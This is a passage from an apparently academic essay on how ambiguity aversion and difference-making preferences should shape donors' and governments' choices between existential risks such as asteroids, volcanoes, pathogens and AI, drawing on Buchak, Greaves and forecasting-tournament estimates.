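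Halving C removes between 0.5 and 2 points, and so does halving D. A donor who maximises her own worst-case difference therefore chooses the third risk, where she is sure to remove 0.6. If both donors reason this way, they remove 1.2 points between them. If they had halved C and D, they would have removed exactly 2.5 points, whichever expert was right. Two donors who cared about the total could also end up removing only 1.2, but they could avoid this by coordinating, because once each knows the other will halve one ambiguous risk, her best choice is to halve the other. Coordinating doesn't help donors who each count only their own contribution.

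Greaves and colleagues conclude that such preferences can't be purely benevolent, though they admit the argument isn't conclusive. They also leave open whether the preferences are wrong. Someone may prefer an effect she can be sure of because she wants her own life to be meaningful, as well as wanting the world to be better.

Buchak (2023), in *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?*, treats the question as more open. She asks whether giving is an individual enterprise, in which each donor takes everyone else's behaviour as fixed, or a collective one, in which all the donors ask together how to use their money. On the collective view, C and D belong to one portfolio and the donors would choose the 2.5 points. Buchak also observes that people who want to make the most difference with their own money in effect treat the rest of the world as free of uncertainty, which may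 explain why many of them spread small donations over several charities.

A third position keeps the concern with difference but modifies it. St Jules (2024), in *Better difference-making views*, has substantial sympathy for this concern but objects that the standard version favours inaction, because it measures every option against doing nothing and almost anything we do might backfire. One of his suggestions is to use each option in turn as the baseline. This reverses the result in the example with A and B. Halving B removes at most 0.45 points less than halving A, while halving A could remove up to 2 points less than halving B. Someone who wants to limit this shortfall therefore halves B. A drawback is that her choice between two options can now depend on whether a third is available.

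For a government, the outcome standard seems easier to defend, because people gain little from a policy whose effect is easy to demonstrate if it leaves them in greater danger. But when combined with maxmin, the standard rewards ignorance. If worse evidence widened B's range to 0–10%, a maxmin chooser would pay up to twice as much to halve the risk. An agency that wants a larger budget therefore has a reason to leave its subject poorly understood.

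### Nearby charity and existential insurance

Buchak uses alpha-maxmin to compare a reliable charity with work on existential risk. The charity, such as one that distributes bed nets, adds 1 unit of utility. What she calls existential insurance, such as a campaign against nuclear weapons, lowers the probability of a disaster that would cost 100. Her central estimate is that a donation lowers it by one percentage point, so on average the insurance is also worth 1. But the reduction could be up to s points larger or smaller, so its alpha-maxmin value is

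1 − (2α − 1)s.

(Buchak puts α on the best case, so the formula here reverses hers.) With s = 0.5 and α = 0.75, the insurance is worth 0.75. Anyone with α above one half therefore prefers the charity.

Risk aversion has the opposite effect. If the probabilities were known, someone who gave extra weight to bad outcomes would prefer the insurance, because it helps when things would otherwise be worst. A person who dislikes both risk and ambiguity could choose either, depending on which dislike is stronger.

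Buchak's result depends on what is ambiguous. In her example, the probability of the disaster is known and only the donation's effect is ambiguous, so the outcome and difference standards agree. In earlier sections, by contrast, the safeguard had a known effect on an ambiguous risk.

Two extreme cases show how much this matters. Suppose the charity is worth 1 and a catastrophe is worth −1,000. In the first case, a project would certainly prevent the catastrophe, but the probability that one is coming could be anything from 0 to 1. Judged by the total outcome, the project scores 0 and the charity scores 1 − 1,000α, so the project is better for any α above 0.001. In the second case, the catastrophe is certain unless the project works, and the probability that it works could be anything from 0 to 1. The project now scores −1,000α and the charity scores −999, so a maxmin chooser gives to the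 charity, but anyone with an α below 0.999 chooses the project.

The second case favors the project by allowing a chance of success as high as 1. If the chance were at most 0.1%, the charity would be better for every α above zero. Most real projects are ambiguous in both ways, because we don't know how large the danger is or how much the money would help. A set of priors for choosing between projects therefore needs a range for their effects as well as for the risks, and surveys of extinction risk cover only the risks.

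### One set for all the risks

A decision maker who compares several risks also has to decide whether to give each its own interval or build a single set of distributions that covers them all. Separate intervals can hide the advantage of splitting money between risks, as they do for C and D. Suppose a donor can afford either to halve one of these risks or to cut both by a quarter. If she halves C, the total remaining risk is 4.5% in the worst case. If she cuts both, it is 3.75% according to both experts. But if she records only that each risk lies between 1% and 4%, her set also allows both to be 4%. The worst case is then 6% whether she halves one risk or cuts both.

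This fits Buchak's general result that ambiguity aversion gives a donor a reason to diversify only if the probabilities constrain each other. Here they do, because the two experts agree on the 5% total, a constraint that is lost if each risk is given a separate interval.

Tournament participants who gave higher probabilities for one risk tended to give higher probabilities for others. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* also reports that the participants who best predicted other people's forecasts gave lower probabilities for every source of risk. Some of this correlation may reflect real connections between risks, since progress in AI could make bioweapons easier to build. But *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) notes that estimates are correlated even for risks that seem unrelated, and suggests that general optimism or pessimism is partly responsible.

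If pessimism raises all of a person's estimates by a similar factor, it affects how large the risks look much more than which one looks largest. In the tournament, superforecasters' median estimates were 2.13% for a catastrophe from AI and 0.8% for one from an engineered pathogen, while experts' medians were 12% and 3%. If a government could halve the AI risk with money that now halves the pathogen risk, moving the money would lower the total risk by about 0.7 percentage points on the superforecasters' figures and 4.5 on the experts', so both groups would favour the move.

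Separate intervals hide this agreement. They put AI at 2.13–12% and pathogens at 0.8–3%, which allows the superforecasters' figure for AI to be paired with the experts' figure for pathogens. On that combination, which neither group's medians support, moving the money would *raise* the total risk by about 0.4 points. A maxmin chooser who judged the move by its worst-case difference would leave the money where it was, and E-admissibility would permit her to. (The two expert medians come from specialists in different fields, so even this joint set is only an approximation. A proper one would need each participant's answers to both questions.)

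### Physics for one risk and surveys for another

Building a single set of probabilities is harder when the evidence comes in different forms. Greaves and colleagues note that estimates of what asteroid defence achieves are fairly well constrained, while those for human-made risks involve much more guesswork. But both kinds of estimate can be expressed as similar numbers. Greaves and MacAskill use a figure of one in 120,000 for how much $1 billion could lower the chance of an asteroid collision this century. For AI, they suggest a plausible credence of at least one in 100,000 that the same sum would avert an existential catastrophe. Rethink Priorities, in *Causes and uncertainty*, warns that estimates are hard to compare when the models behind them differ greatly in ambiguity.

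The difference in method can change priorities even when neither danger changes. Suppose the government had estimated risk A from a survey instead of a physical model, and the answers ran from 0.05% to 6%. With B still at 0.1–5%, both earlier conclusions would be reversed. Halving A would leave the smaller worst-case total, 8% against 8.5%, while halving B would have the larger worst-case effect, 0.05 percentage points against 0.025.

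Natural risks also look more certain than they are if we consider only how often the hazard occurs. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite estimates that asteroids at least 1 km across hit the Earth about once every 500,000 years, and those at least 5 km across about once every 6 million years. Which figure is relevant depends on how large an impact would have to be to kill everyone, which is partly a matter of judgment. *Extinction of the human species* stresses that a disaster would have to eliminate virtually all humans across a wide range of environments. If we aren't sure whether 1 km is enough, the range of probabilities for extinction by asteroid spans at least a factor of twelve.

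Even the frequencies can be disputed. One published estimate is that eruptions ejecting more than 1,000 cubic kilometres of material happen once every 1.1 million years, while another is once every 17,000 years, a 65-fold difference. The higher frequency is well above the bound of one in 87,000 per year on natural extinction, which suggests that most such eruptions don't threaten the whole species. Archaeological evidence from the largest eruption of the past two million years, about 74,000 years ago, fits this view, as communities in South Africa thrived before and after it.

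A procedure shared by all the risks would first fix the event and the period, such as extinction by 2100, and split each risk into how often the hazard occurs and how likely it is to kill everyone. The same respondents would then answer both questions for every risk, after seeing the available records and models. The organisers would trim answers and handle zeros the same way for every risk. If they added a margin for errors in the asteroid models, they would also have to consider what errors the people forecasting AI risk might share, since a wide spread of opinion may not cover them.

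The 2022 tournament made estimates for different risks partly comparable, since its participants forecast extinction from AI, nuclear war and natural causes under a single definition. But forecasters' opinions are a poor substitute for good physical evidence. Grilo reports that 9 of 159 forecasters put the risk of extinction from natural causes other than disease at exactly zero, although large asteroids do hit the Earth. Using the tournament forecasts for every risk would make the sets more comparable, but it would make the asteroid set worse.

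It seems better to use the same standard for excluding probabilities for every risk, even though the evidence differs. With a likelihood threshold of τ = 0.15, for example, 200,000 years of survival rules out most high rates of natural extinction, while a few years of experience with advanced AI rules out very little. The AI set would still be wider, but the extra width would reflect the shorter record. As a check, the decision maker could then rebuild the asteroid set from the survey. If her priorities changed, she would know that they depended on the method and could examine the survey answers that caused the change.

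Asking about natural extinction can also test the forecasters. Over the tournament's 78 years, the bound of one in 14,000 per year comes to about 0.56%. A participant who gives a higher probability has to explain why our ancestors survived so long, or why natural hazards have become deadlier since. One who can't may also have overestimated the risk from AI, if the same pessimism influenced both answers. But a forecaster can misjudge the risk from volcanoes and still be right about AI, so a wrong answer is a better reason to question her than to remove her from the set.
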